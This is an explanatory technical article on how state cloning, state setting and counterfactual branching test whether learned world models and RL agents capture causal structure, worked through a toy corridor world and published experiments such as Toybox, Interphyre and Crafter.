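# Counterfactual intervention and state cloning as tests of causal structure in learned world models

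## World models, interventions and counterfactuals: the background

A world model is a learned system that predicts the future states or observations of an environment, usually given an action. The environment can be a video game, a road, a board game or a table with a robot arm. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of the environment, including the actions if they were recorded, until its predictions come close to the next step in the recordings. They don't write the environment's rules into the model.

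The idea of a world model predates the neural networks now used to learn one. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them. Jürgen Schmidhuber later gave a controller a second module, the "world model", to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea's influence in deep learning to Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations from its own learned model.

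The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and proposes a broad definition: a compressed model of how the physical world changes, within finite computing resources. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, is stricter and requires an internal summary that reaches beyond the current observation, a rule for how that summary changes over time, and predictions that reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. The last requirement is the hardest to check, because a recording contains only the actions the agent took.

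### The main kinds

A recurrent latent model compresses each observation into a short code and updates an internal memory at every step. The standard design is DreamerV3, which *NashDreamer* (2026) builds on for games with hidden information.

Video models predict the pictures themselves, either as a sequence of discrete codes (token models) or by repeatedly removing noise from a random image (diffusion models). NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a diffusion model that represents actions as tokens alongside the video. In one mode, the model generates the video that should follow from given actions.

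In a world model that predicts in feature space, a separate network turns each picture into a grid of numbers, called features, and the world model predicts the next grid rather than pixels. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of this type with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 robot datasets covering 12 platforms.

Sequence models of games take a list of moves and predict the next one. OthelloGPT, which researchers still use as a test case, was trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted probes to it (a probe is a small model that reads a variable out of a network's activations) and found that they separate legal from illegal moves accurately. The networks are small by current standards. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses eight layers and 20 million game sequences for a model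 of a single game. Board games suit this work because the moves fix the board exactly, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out for chess, so a claim about a model's internal board is either right or wrong. Interventions are complicated by the fact that a move in these models is both the action and the thing to predict, so changing an action means changing an entry in the input sequence.

### State, observation, policy, rollout, hidden state

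At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one. The *state* is everything needed to determine the distribution of what happens next. An *observation* is what the agent receives, often a camera image, and it can omit part of the state. For example, a photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show which way the ball is travelling.

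The omission can be large even in a simple simulator. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) simulated pushing soft discs and bars, ran the simulation twice from the same state with different commands, and compared the images one step later. Of 3,000 pairs, 1,246 (41.5%) were identical in every pixel although the particles had moved differently. The pushes were weak, and the typical difference in position was below a thousandth of a pixel, so coarse images account for much of this. But about a third of the pairs were still identical after five steps. A model that receives only these identical images cannot learn from them how the two outcomes differ at that step.

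An *action* is whatever the agent can choose at a step, such as a heading, a motor command or a chess move. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks actions. The policy the agent followed during recording determines which actions the recordings contain and in which situations.

A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted or simulated steps from a starting state. A world model produces one by taking its own predictions as input. RoboJEPA, for example, predicts the features of the next frame, adds them to the features it already has, and predicts the frame after that. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes how DreamerV3's policy learns from rollouts in the compressed code, without generating pictures.

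A model's *hidden state*, also called its memory, consists of the internal activations it carries from step to step. It is distinct from the state, which belongs to the environment. In Dreamer-type models, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), a deterministic vector carries the memory, and a random code accompanies it. While the model is observing, it samples this code using the latest observation. In an imagined rollout, which has no new observations, it samples the code from its own prediction. A transformer has no single memory vector, but its stored activations for earlier steps do the same job.

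Ideally, the hidden state supplies what the current picture omits, but current systems do this imperfectly. Google DeepMind's page for *Genie 4*, an interactive video world model, lists among its limitations that visual details and object permanence can drift and that a session lasts around a minute.

### Prediction, intervention, individual counterfactual

People ask world models three different kinds of questions, often in similar words. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes them using the example of a boat in a current that no one on board can see.

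- **Prediction.** Given where the boat is and how its pilot usually steers, where will it be shortly?
- **Intervention.** If someone sets the heading to east, whatever the pilot would have chosen, where will the boat end up on average over the currents it might meet?
- **Individual counterfactual.** The pilot steered north and the boat missed the buoy. Where would it have ended up on an easterly heading, in the very current that it met?

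Let the next state be s′ = F(s, a, ε), where s is the present state, a is the action and ε is the chance disturbance, here the current. The predictive distribution is P(s′ | s), the distribution of next states under the policy that produced the data. The interventional distribution is P(s′ | s, do(a)), where "do" marks an action imposed from outside. An individual counterfactual is F(s, a*, ε), the next state under another action a* with the same ε that produced the observed outcome. Only the counterfactual uses the observed outcome, which carries information about ε, so it can separate a bad decision from bad luck.

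Causal researchers call these three layers Pearl's hierarchy, after Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. Its example of seeing is what a symptom reveals about a disease, and its example of doing is whether an aspirin will cure a headache. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual questions look back at past events. In general, information from one layer is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. Recordings alone may not reveal what an imposed action does, and even complete knowledge of average effects may not determine what would have happened in a particular episode.

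A world model that accepts an action as input can at best answer the interventional question. Developers often claim more for such models. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists developers of driving models who call their generated videos counterfactual, although the model received only the opening of a drive and an alternative manoeuvre. In one of the paper's simulated cases, a red car comes out of a side street after that opening. A rerun of the same world shows that the car would have emerged even if the driver had accelerated, but the car is missing from the model's video of the acceleration. That video may be a perfectly good answer to "what might happen if the driver accelerates here?", but it doesn't show what would have happened on this drive, because the model had no access to the part of the recording in which the car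 appeared.

### A corridor with two bodies

A toy world small enough to check by hand makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. A corridor has ten squares in a row, numbered from left to right, and holds a red body and a blue body, which may share a square. At each step the agent gives red an action of −1, 0 or +1, and red moves by that many squares. Blue repeats, one step later, the action that red was given. With probability 1/4 a gust pushes red one further square to the right. Away from the ends of the corridor the rules are:

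red: rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + aₜ + gₜ

blue: bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + aₜ₋₁

Here r and b are the squares that red and blue occupy, a is the action, and g is 1 if there is a gust and 0 otherwise. Blue moves according to the command, regardless of where red actually went, so a gust never affects blue's position.

In one example, red is on square 4, blue is on square 7 and the last action was −1. The agent now chooses +1. Red moves to square 5 with probability 3/4 and to square 6 with probability 1/4, while blue moves to square 6 in either case. One step later, blue returns to square 7 whatever red does.

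The full state of the corridor has four parts: red's square, blue's square, the last action and the random number generator's current internal value. A picture of the corridor shows only the two squares. That isn't enough to predict where blue will go, because the same picture would have led to blue on square 8 if the last action had been +1. The two squares and the last action determine the probability of each possible next step. The generator's value determines the gusts, and therefore which of those steps happens.

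The program that runs these rules is the *reference simulator*, which generates the true outcomes used to check a world model. A world model of the corridor has less information. If it receives the actions, it can keep the latest one in its hidden state. If it receives only pictures, it has to infer the action from red's movement, and the gusts make that inference uncertain. When red has stayed put, the action was either 0 without a gust or −1 with one, and if the agent picks its three actions equally often, 0 is three times as likely. No realistic model could recover the generator's value from a few pictures, so the best it can do is give each future gust a probability of 1/4.

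### Why a good predictor may still be wrong about causes

Suppose a world model reproduces a set of corridor recordings without error, and each episode repeats a single action throughout. After the first step, blue's move always equals the previous action, but it also equals the current action and, soon, blue's own previous move. A model that makes blue's move depend on the wrong one of these will still make no mistakes on the recordings.

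An operator who can feel a gust coming causes a different problem. This operator chooses −1 whenever a gust is due and 0 otherwise. Red never moves in the recordings, so a model that always predicts "red stays" is perfect on them. But if somebody imposes −1 regardless of the wind, red moves left three times out of four.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives conditions under which such failures cannot occur. Two matter most here. First, the recorded history must contain everything the policy used to pick the action, apart from independent randomness. Second, the recordings must include that action in that situation. Under these conditions, and some standard technical ones, the distribution of outcomes after a recorded action equals the distribution after an imposed one. The operator who feels the wind violates the first condition, and the operator with the constant action violates the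 second. A hidden part of the state is not a problem if the policy did not use it.

The theorem concerns the true distribution of the data, however, which a trained network may not match. The network's prediction error can also be low for uninteresting reasons, especially in feature space, where the network helps shape the features it predicts. Subramanian compared training for prediction alone with training that also rewards varied features. Prediction alone gave an error 8.36 times lower over ten steps, but most of the variation in its feature space lay along a few directions, which can make prediction easy. A model can also have a low error while almost ignoring its action input.

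Prediction error is still useful. Zholus and colleagues found that the error of RoboJEPA's rollouts correlates strongly with success at planning robot tasks. But the models they compared all share one recipe and one frozen encoder, and ranking such similar models gives little evidence about whether any of them has the causes right.

Testing a world model's causal structure takes an intervention, in which someone changes one thing and checks what else changes. *State cloning* copies a complete state so that several rollouts, or *branches*, can start from it. *State setting* changes a variable to a chosen value and continues the rollout from there. A tester can also simulate an action that the agent did not take, with either new random events or the ones that actually occurred. Other interventions edit the network's hidden state. The *body-swap test* swaps the positions, appearances or control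 of two bodies, such as a red one and a blue one, and checks whether the predictions change to match.

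## Copying a state and running it twice

State cloning, the first of these interventions, takes four steps:

1. Run the environment to the moment of interest and save the state.
2. Restore the saved state into two branches.
3. Change one thing in one branch, usually the next action, and leave the other branch alone.
4. Run both branches for the same number of steps and compare them.

If the copy is complete, the branches have the same past, so any later difference between them comes from the change or from chance events they did not share. Recordings rarely allow this comparison, because a drive on which the driver braked and another on which the driver accelerated will usually also differ in traffic, speed and road. To test a world model, a tester clones the state of the reference simulator to get a pair of true outcomes, then checks whether the model predicts both.

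### What a complete copy contains

The obvious parts of a state are the positions and velocities of the bodies. If a copy omits the velocities, a ball that was flying sideways starts from rest and drops straight down.

According to the *Simulation* page for MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research, the physics state also includes a history buffer and the internal activation of actuators such as artificial muscles. The buffer holds earlier commands and sensor readings for parts that respond with a delay. The last action has the same role in the corridor because blue has not yet carried it out, so a copy without it looks right at first but then moves incorrectly.

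Timers are easy to forget when saving a state because no physical object corresponds to them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) introduces Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles that run on the Box2D engine. Many count as solved only after two objects have stayed in contact for a set time. In one sample level, a green ball has to touch the floor for three seconds. If a tester saves the state after 2.9 seconds of contact but omits the timer, the original run succeeds 0.1 seconds later, while the clone needs another three seconds even though its ball is in the same place. An Interphyre snapshot therefore includes accumulated contact times as well as positions, velocities, shape properties, active contacts and the settings of the solver (the routine that calculates contact forces).

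A solver can also carry numbers over from one step to the next. MuJoCo's iterative solver starts from the previous step's accelerations, which is called a warm start. The problem it solves has a single best answer, so if the solver converges, the starting point has no perceptible effect on that step. But in many physical systems tiny differences grow exponentially, so runs with different warm starts soon diverge. MuJoCo therefore includes the warm-start accelerations in the integration state, its term for the full set of inputs to the next step. Two runs with the same integration state and the same model of the bodies produce identical results. If a tester copies only positions and velocities, the branches can diverge without any intervention, and the tester could easily mistake the divergence for an effect of the action.

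Some tools let users save a state without its random number generator. One is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs Atari games for research on game-playing agents. Shimmy's *Atari Environments*, the documentation of a Python wrapper for ALE, describes two kinds of saved state. The default kind omits the generator, and according to the documentation, "Restoring this state will not give an identical environment." The other kind restores the whole system, including its pseudo-randomness. An older version of the ALE source code, reproduced in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, has a separate pair of save and restore functions for each kind.

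The generator matters because ALE adds chance to the games. By default, Shimmy's wrapper makes the environment repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, so the previous action is part of the state, as it is in the corridor. The wrapper can also randomly vary how many frames an action lasts, using a second generator. A complete copy must include both generators and the previous action. Leaving the generators out can still be the right choice for an interventional question, which is about the average over the outcomes that could follow from one state. Clones with fresh random numbers sample those outcomes.

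Copying a generator's seed is not enough either. According to the *RandomGenerator:setState* page in the documentation for LÖVR, a virtual-reality programming framework, the seed is the generator's starting state, not its current state. If a tester restores the corridor mid-episode and resets the generator to its seed, the next gust will repeat the episode's first gust. Two branches that both restart from the seed get the same gusts, so comparing them is sound, but neither continues the original episode.

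If an agent with a memory keeps acting in each run, the copied state must include that memory. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) use snapshots to test customer-service agents built on language models. Before each message from a simulated user, their program saves the conversation, the agent's state, the state of its tools, the context of the user simulator and the original random seed. It can then return to any saved point and send the agent a different message. An agent restored without the conversation might ask again for a booking number it already had, and a tester could wrongly blame the new message.

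Changing only one thing is harder in a sentence than in a number. Nakash and colleagues want the new message to be worded differently but keep the user's intent. In the airline tasks, a language model later classified 25.27% of the new messages as missing the intent, compared with 28.12% of the user simulator's original messages. So a failure after a branch may be due to a different request as well as to different wording.

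### The same-action check

The *same-action check* tests whether a copy is complete, which a list of components can't guarantee because the list may have gaps. A tester gives the original and the clone the same actions, and the two must stay identical at every step. If they don't, either the copy omitted something or the program is not deterministic.

Suppose red is on square 4 of the corridor, blue is on square 7, and the last action was −1. A tester copies both positions and the generator's value but forgets the last action, so the program sets it to 0 in the clone. Pictures of the original and the clone are identical. Both then receive the action +1, and red moves identically in both, including any effect of the gust. But blue carries out the −1 in the original and moves to square 6, while in the clone it stays on square 7. One step later, blue carries out the +1 in both, reaching square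 7 in the original and square 8 in the clone. Blue's two positions stay one square apart as long as it doesn't hit a wall in either run.

The clone has to be compared with the original, not just with another clone. Two clones made from this faulty copy both start with a last action of 0, so they agree with each other even though both are wrong. The check should also run from many different states, because the faulty copy would have passed if the last action really had been 0.

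Running more steps also makes a faulty copy easier to detect. Suppose the copy includes the last action but not the generator's value, so the clone draws its own gusts. On any one step, the two runs have the same gust outcome with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8, so a one-step check would miss the fault more often than not. Over ten steps with red clear of the walls, the chance of missing it falls to (5/8)¹⁰, or below 1%.

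A weaker check is to restore the state and read it back. The ubi-coro tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State* saves a state, runs five random steps, restores the state and checks that the restored numbers match the saved ones within a small tolerance. This confirms that the saved numbers came back, but it cannot reveal a variable that the tester never saved, and a difference within the tolerance can still grow later.

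### Sharing chance events between branches

Once a copy passes the check, the tester can measure an action contrast, the difference between the outcomes of two actions from the same state. Suppose red is on square 4, and one branch receives +1 while the other receives −1. After one step, red's positions are

r₁ = 4 + 1 + g₁

r₂ = 4 − 1 + g₂

and the contrast is D = r₁ − r₂ = 2 + g₁ − g₂.

Each gust variable has variance 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the branches draw their gusts independently, the variances add and D has variance 3/8. It equals 2 in five pairs out of eight and 1 or 3 in the rest. If the branches share the generator's value, g₁ = g₂ and the gusts cancel, so D is 2 in every pair and its variance is 0.

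Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. It relies on a general formula:

Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

Sharing random numbers lowers the variance of D when it makes the two outcomes rise and fall together, so that their covariance is positive. The average of D is 2 with or without sharing. With independent gusts, a tester needs 150 pairs to bring the standard error of that average down to 0.05, whereas one pair with a shared gust gives the exact answer.

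The advantage of sharing gusts grows with the length of the run. Suppose the actions differ only at the first step and are 0 for the next three. Red cannot reach a wall in these four steps, because a gust at every step would take it no further than square 9. With independent gusts, the variance of the contrast after four steps is 4 × 3/8 = 3/2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 squares against a true contrast of 2. With shared gusts, the variance is still 0.

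The result changes at a wall. Suppose red is on square 9 and the wall stops it at square 10. Under +1, red ends on square 10 with or without a gust. Under 0, it ends on square 9 in calm air and on square 10 in a gust. The contrast is 1 without a gust and 0 with one. Its variance is 3/16 whether or not the branches share the gust, because the gust affects only the 0 branch. This variance is a real feature of the corridor, since the action's effect depends on the wind.

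Sharing random numbers also requires both branches to use each number for the same purpose. The corridor draws exactly one number per step, so both branches use the same number at the same step. In a program that draws an extra number whenever two bodies collide, a collision in only one branch would shift every later draw in that branch.

### Branches in a physics puzzle and on a desktop computer

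In one Interphyre puzzle, the player drops a red ball onto a catapult's arm, which throws a green ball towards a basket. Chandra and colleagues save the state when the red ball touches the arm, rather than at a fixed step, because the contact comes at a different step in each layout. They then run another 30 steps, about half a second, until the green ball is in the air, and branch there. They leave one branch unchanged, remove a black ball in another, and shrink the red ball in a third. They do this in two layouts, each with an action known to solve it.

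| Layout | Unchanged | Black ball removed | Red ball shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 8: green ball bounces off the black ball | success | failure | success |
| Seed 5: green ball flies straight in | success | success | failure |

The black ball is necessary in one layout and irrelevant in the other, so the result of a clone test applies only to the state that was copied. A world model that had learned only an average effect of removing the ball would be wrong in both layouts. Comparing the branches also doesn't establish the mechanism behind a different outcome. Chandra and colleagues attribute the failure in the last column to a change in the launch, although by their own account the green ball was already in the air when they shrank the red one.

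Interphyre's sample code starts a fresh environment for every branch and replays the episode from its seed up to the contact. Replay reaches the same state twice without a snapshot, so there is no need to decide what a snapshot should contain. However, it works only if the simulator is fully deterministic, as Interphyre is for a fixed seed, and it takes longer when the branch point comes later in the episode.

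The state of a desktop computer is far larger, and its next screen depends partly on things outside the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, studied agents that operate ordinary software with mouse and keyboard. Their system tries candidate actions in separate virtual machines before the agent commits to an action. The virtualisation software, QEMU, first saves the main machine's processor, memory, device and disk state in a single checkpoint. Each branch then receives its own full copy, because a file changed in one branch could appear in another if they shared writable storage.

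After restoring a machine, the system re-establishes the network, because the old connections no longer work, and waits until the screen stops changing. It then compares the branches' starting screens with one another using a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar pictures. Because this check compares only the clones' screens, it can miss a difference in memory that is not yet visible.

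Nguyen and colleagues also compared the branches with the main machine. The agent's chosen action runs once in its branch and again on the main machine, so the comparison tests whether the same action produces the same state. Of 237,709 states, 2,298 (0.97%) did not match. Of about 40 mismatches the researchers labelled by hand, around 70% were changes to web pages, such as a different advertisement, and the rest were differences in how programs ran. In one case, installing Spotify took four seconds on the main machine and more than five in the branch. A mismatch rate below 1% is low enough for choosing between actions with large visible effects. A tester looking for small effects would have to measure how often branches differ under the same action and treat that as the background level. Checkpointing the machine cannot prevent differences in advertisements, because the server that picks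 them is not part of the copy.

### When a branch counts as a counterfactual

A pair of branches does not automatically answer a counterfactual question. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CG-World*, set out a protocol for labelling branches in a dataset built from commercial computer-graphics projects, whose files preserve the underlying scene as well as the finished video. The protocol distinguishes five kinds of branch:

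- A **factual trajectory** is the recorded run itself.
- An **observational intervention** shows the same run differently, for example from another camera or in other lighting.
- An **action intervention** starts from the same state and applies a different action.
- A **mechanism intervention** starts from the same state and changes one or a few of the variables that govern the physics, such as friction or mass.
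- A **strict counterfactual** has to meet four criteria. It refers to a factual run that happened and that the dataset records in full. It keeps the exogenous context of that run, meaning the outside influences and chance events. Someone has actually executed the alternative. And the dataset records the effect in that individual case.

The second criterion is harder to meet. Suppose that in a recorded corridor episode the agent chose +1 on square 4, a gust came, and red landed on square 6. A tester restores the state before the move and chooses −1. If the branch randomly draws again whether a gust comes, red lands on square 3 or 4, and the branch is at most an action intervention. If the branch keeps the recorded gust, red lands on square 4, and the tester can conclude that the choice of action made a difference of two squares in this episode.

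The branch subset of CG-World shows containers being handled on a tabletop. It has 1,000 families of branches, each built around one factual run. The families include 100,000 observational interventions, which change only how the scene looks, 5,000 strict counterfactuals with a different action (such as a different grasp position, speed or tilt) and 5,000 with a different mechanism (such as different friction or a different liquid level). Observational interventions therefore make up ten out of eleven alternative branches. A model can learn from them that a new camera angle does not change the physics, but they contain no information about the effects of actions.

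About 9% of the subset comes from earlier versions of the graphics projects, and a program generated the rest. The generated branches are easier to trust because a program can hold everything else fixed. An artist who revises a shot may well change several things at once, so a pair of project versions would need close checking before counting as a strict counterfactual.

### Cloning a learned model

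Testing a world model often means cloning the model as well as the environment. This starts with copying the model's hidden state, which is the memory vector and random code in a Dreamer-type model, or the stored activations in a transformer. If the model samples its predictions, the copy must also include the state of the random number generator that picks the codes or, in a diffusion model, the random image from which generation starts.

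The same-action check works here as well. Two clones of the model with the same hidden state, noise and action should give the same prediction, apart from small numerical differences that some hardware introduces. A tester can also leave the noise independent on purpose, which shows how much the model's predictions vary when the action stays the same. That figure guards against a common mistake. Suppose a video model ignores its action input completely. Given two actions and independent noise, it still produces two different videos, and a viewer may take the difference for an effect of the action. With shared noise, the same model produces the same video twice, which exposes the fault. (Whether shared noise also stands for the same gust inside a learned model is a separate question, for the section on holding chance events fixed.)

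The model's hidden state must also match the state of the reference simulator. In the corridor example, with blue on square 7 and a last action of −1, the simulator moves blue to square 6. Suppose a tester restores the simulator to the state before this move but restarts the world model from a single picture, which does not show the last action. If the agent picks its three actions equally often, the model's best prediction is a probability of 1/3 each for squares 6, 7 and 8. The model will appear not to have learned how blue moves, but only because the restart erased its record of the last action. Using a hidden state from a different episode is worse, because if the last action in that episode was +1, the model will confidently predict square 8.

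A tester can avoid such mismatched pairs by running the simulator and the model side by side from the start of the episode, feeding the model every observation and action, and saving the states of both at the same step.

Action contrasts can hide the problem. Suppose the freshly started model samples a guess for the last action, and the tester compares +1 with −1 two steps ahead. If the two branches share the sampling noise, both make the same guess, so the error cancels and the contrast for blue is the correct 2 squares, although each prediction may be wrong. If the noise is independent, the guesses can differ and the contrast has a variance of 4/3. A tester should therefore check the individual predictions against the simulator as well as the difference between them.

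## Setting a state to a chosen value

*State setting* means changing a variable in the environment to a chosen value. Unlike cloning, which copies a state that has occurred, it can create a state that no episode produced. For example, a tester can restore the corridor to the moment when red is on square 4 and blue is on square 7, then move red to square 2 without changing anything else. Swapping the two bodies' positions is also state setting. Editing a network's activations is not, because that changes the model rather than the environment.

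Setting a state takes more knowledge than copying one. A program can copy an Atari game's memory without knowing what the bits mean, but moving the ball requires knowing which bits hold its position. ALE provides a game's state only as a picture or as 1,024 bits of memory. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, judged that testing agents this way would first require a long effort to work out what the bits mean, so they rewrote the game instead.

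### Reachable, unreachable and impossible states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by how an agent could end up in them. The table applies this scheme to the corridor, assuming that every episode starts with red on square 4, blue on square 7 and a last action of 0, and that the agent's policy is always to choose +1.

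| Kind of state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent meets it by following its own policy | Red on 5, blue on 7 |
| Off-policy | Some other policy would lead to it | Red on 3, blue on 7 |
| Unreachable | No policy leads to it, but the rules determine what would happen next | Red on 2, blue on 9 |
| Impossible | The rules give no next step | Red on 12 |

The state with red on 2 and blue on 9 is unreachable. Both bodies receive the same commands, blue one step late, and gusts only push red to the right. Blue therefore never gets more than four squares to the right of red, and the walls don't change that. In this state the gap would be seven. The rules still apply there, so a model that has learned them should predict the next step correctly.

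A wrong prediction in an on-policy state is ordinary prediction error, which a tester could have found without any intervention. In an off-policy state, it shows that the model's accuracy doesn't extend beyond the states the agent usually visits. This matters for anyone who uses the model to plan with a new policy, which will soon reach such states. The error doesn't reveal whether the model learned a wrong rule or had too few examples to learn any.

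Failure in an unreachable state shows that the model learned something that holds only among the states it could have seen, but not that it will fail in any state it will meet. Success there is more informative. Witty and colleagues point out that an agent could store a separate value for every state and, with enough exploration, pass every test on reachable states without having generalised at all. Only tests on unreachable states would reveal this. An impossible state has no right answer, so a test there shows nothing about the model.

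Reachability also depends on where episodes start. If some episodes began with red on 2 and blue on 9, that state would be ordinary.

### Editable Atari games

Toybox is a set of Atari-like games that a tester can pause at any point, edit and resume. Foley and colleagues used its version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break down a wall of bricks. Observers had said that successful agents dig tunnels through the wall on purpose, so that the ball gets above it and clears many bricks at once. Foley and colleagues trained one agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million, and ran 30 trials of each edited state.

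To test for tunnelling, they removed all but one brick from a column and timed how long the agent took to hit the last one, repeating this for every brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit the last brick quickly anywhere on the board, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. However the bricks were arranged, the shorter-trained of the two agents tended to send the ball to the right-hand side, and the other to the centre column. The tunnels that appear in normal play are therefore poor evidence that the agents plan to dig them.

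The agents coped much better with unfamiliar launch angles. The longer-trained agent cleared the level at least once from every angle tested except horizontal. Both agents scored zero from a horizontal launch, but that starting state makes scoring impossible for any player. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounces from side to side forever and never reaches the bricks or the paddle.

*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) extended the suite to two more games, one of which was Amidar, a maze game in which the player fills in line segments and avoids enemies. In the original game the enemies appear to follow fixed loops, probably stored as a table of positions over time. Moving an enemy in such a game has no lasting effect, because the program returns it to its scheduled position at the next step. Tosch and colleagues therefore replaced the enemies' movement rule. Under one new rule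 the enemies turned at random, and under another they chased the player on sight.

Tosch and colleagues also started the enemies close to the player, and the agent did surprisingly well. It was using its jumps, which carry the player past enemies, at the start of the game. With jumping disabled, the player died quickly under every enemy movement rule except the table the agent had trained on. They conclude that their agents may have memorised the enemies' paths and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies, although the score alone would have suggested that they had.

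### Small edits and large failures

Witty and colleagues built an editable version of the game Amidar and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each action, to play it. To produce off-policy states, they handed the agent a game begun by a person or another agent, or forced it to make 10 or 20 random moves. To produce unreachable states, they edited the board before play began by removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or changing the player's starting position.

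Filling in a segment brings the agent closer to finishing the level, but in one example a single filled segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten. When segments were filled in or the starting position was moved, the agents mostly stood still, and the game often ended before they had completed one segment. The networks also overestimated their future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in normal play their errors were small and as often too high as too low.

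An edited game might simply be harder, so Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each edited version. These agents earned 94% of the normal reward with an added segment, 90% with moved starts, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a moved enemy. The versions on which the original agents failed were therefore quite playable. But agents trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so a low score on that version is weak evidence about generalisation.

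Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions, and so trained on more varied states, earned almost twice as much in the unreachable states as the standard agent. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers a possible reason. An agent that trains on only a few states can learn to rely on an accidental cue, such as the background colour. If the cue varies across many states that require the same action, the agent is more likely to ignore it. By this argument, training on a wider range of reachable states also improves behaviour in unreachable ones.

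### Checking explanations by editing the game

Setting the state can also test claims about an agent. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a network's output is most sensitive to, and researchers often assume the agent attends to those parts. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox to change the game's state and let the game draw the result.

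In Breakout, saliency maps highlight the area around a tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on where the tunnel ended up, so it did not depend on the tunnel alone.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Researchers held the score fixed, reset it, randomised it or made it count down, and averaged 50 runs for each edit. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because the player died early, but the maps hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The agent's play therefore depended on the displayed score, but the saliency maps did not reliably show how much.

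Atrey and colleagues also warn about what they call "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change something else that matters. In their example, teleporting the player also changes the player's distance to every enemy, so a change in behaviour afterwards has several possible causes.

A well-known case from Pong shows why it can be useful to break one correlation on purpose. Pong's computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle. The agents failed when the opponent behaved differently, even though the ball's physics had not changed. Testing only against the normal opponent would not have exposed this reliance.

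All these experiments tested agents, whose actions are indirect evidence of what they can predict. An agent that stands still may have mispredicted the next step, or predicted it correctly but valued it wrongly. A world model is easier to test, because a tester can compare its prediction with the reference simulator's result when both are set to the same state.

### Swapping the inventory in a value function

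A value function predicts the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (October 2026) asked whether such a function contains an implicit world model. They trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, so each completed achievement leaves less reward to earn in the episode. The predicted value started high and fell towards zero as the agent progressed. Because the agent has no memory, the value function could only track this progress through the current observation.

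Naderi and colleagues suspected the inventory. From each of 10,000 episodes they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through, and exchanged the inventories. They changed only the 12 inventory entries. Health, food, water and energy stayed the same, as did the terrain, the nearby creatures and every other feature of the observation. If the function reads a full inventory as a sign of progress, two inequalities should hold:

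V(early observation, late inventory) < V(early observation, early inventory)

V(late observation, late inventory) < V(late observation, early inventory)

Both inequalities held in 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs (89.06%). In 100 pairs the two inventories were identical, so they could not hold. Without those pairs the figure is 89.96%.

The result is good evidence that the inventory itself lowers the predicted value. It is weaker evidence for the further conclusion that the function has learned that the world's reward is finite. The reward still available depends on which achievements the agent has already completed, and the inventory is only a sign of that. Emptying it late in an episode removes tools the agent needs for the remaining achievements without making the completed ones available again, so the true value of the edited state should usually fall. The predicted value rises instead because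 the function has learned a correlation between inventory and remaining reward that works well in normal play but is broken by the swap.

Their diamond test comes closer to testing a rule of the game, that an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took states from just before a successful collection and created four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe. In 3,330 of 3,483 states (95.61%), the version with both had the highest value. Separate preferences for diamonds and pickaxes could also produce this result. But the inventory usually lowers the value, which makes a general preference for owning a pickaxe less likely.

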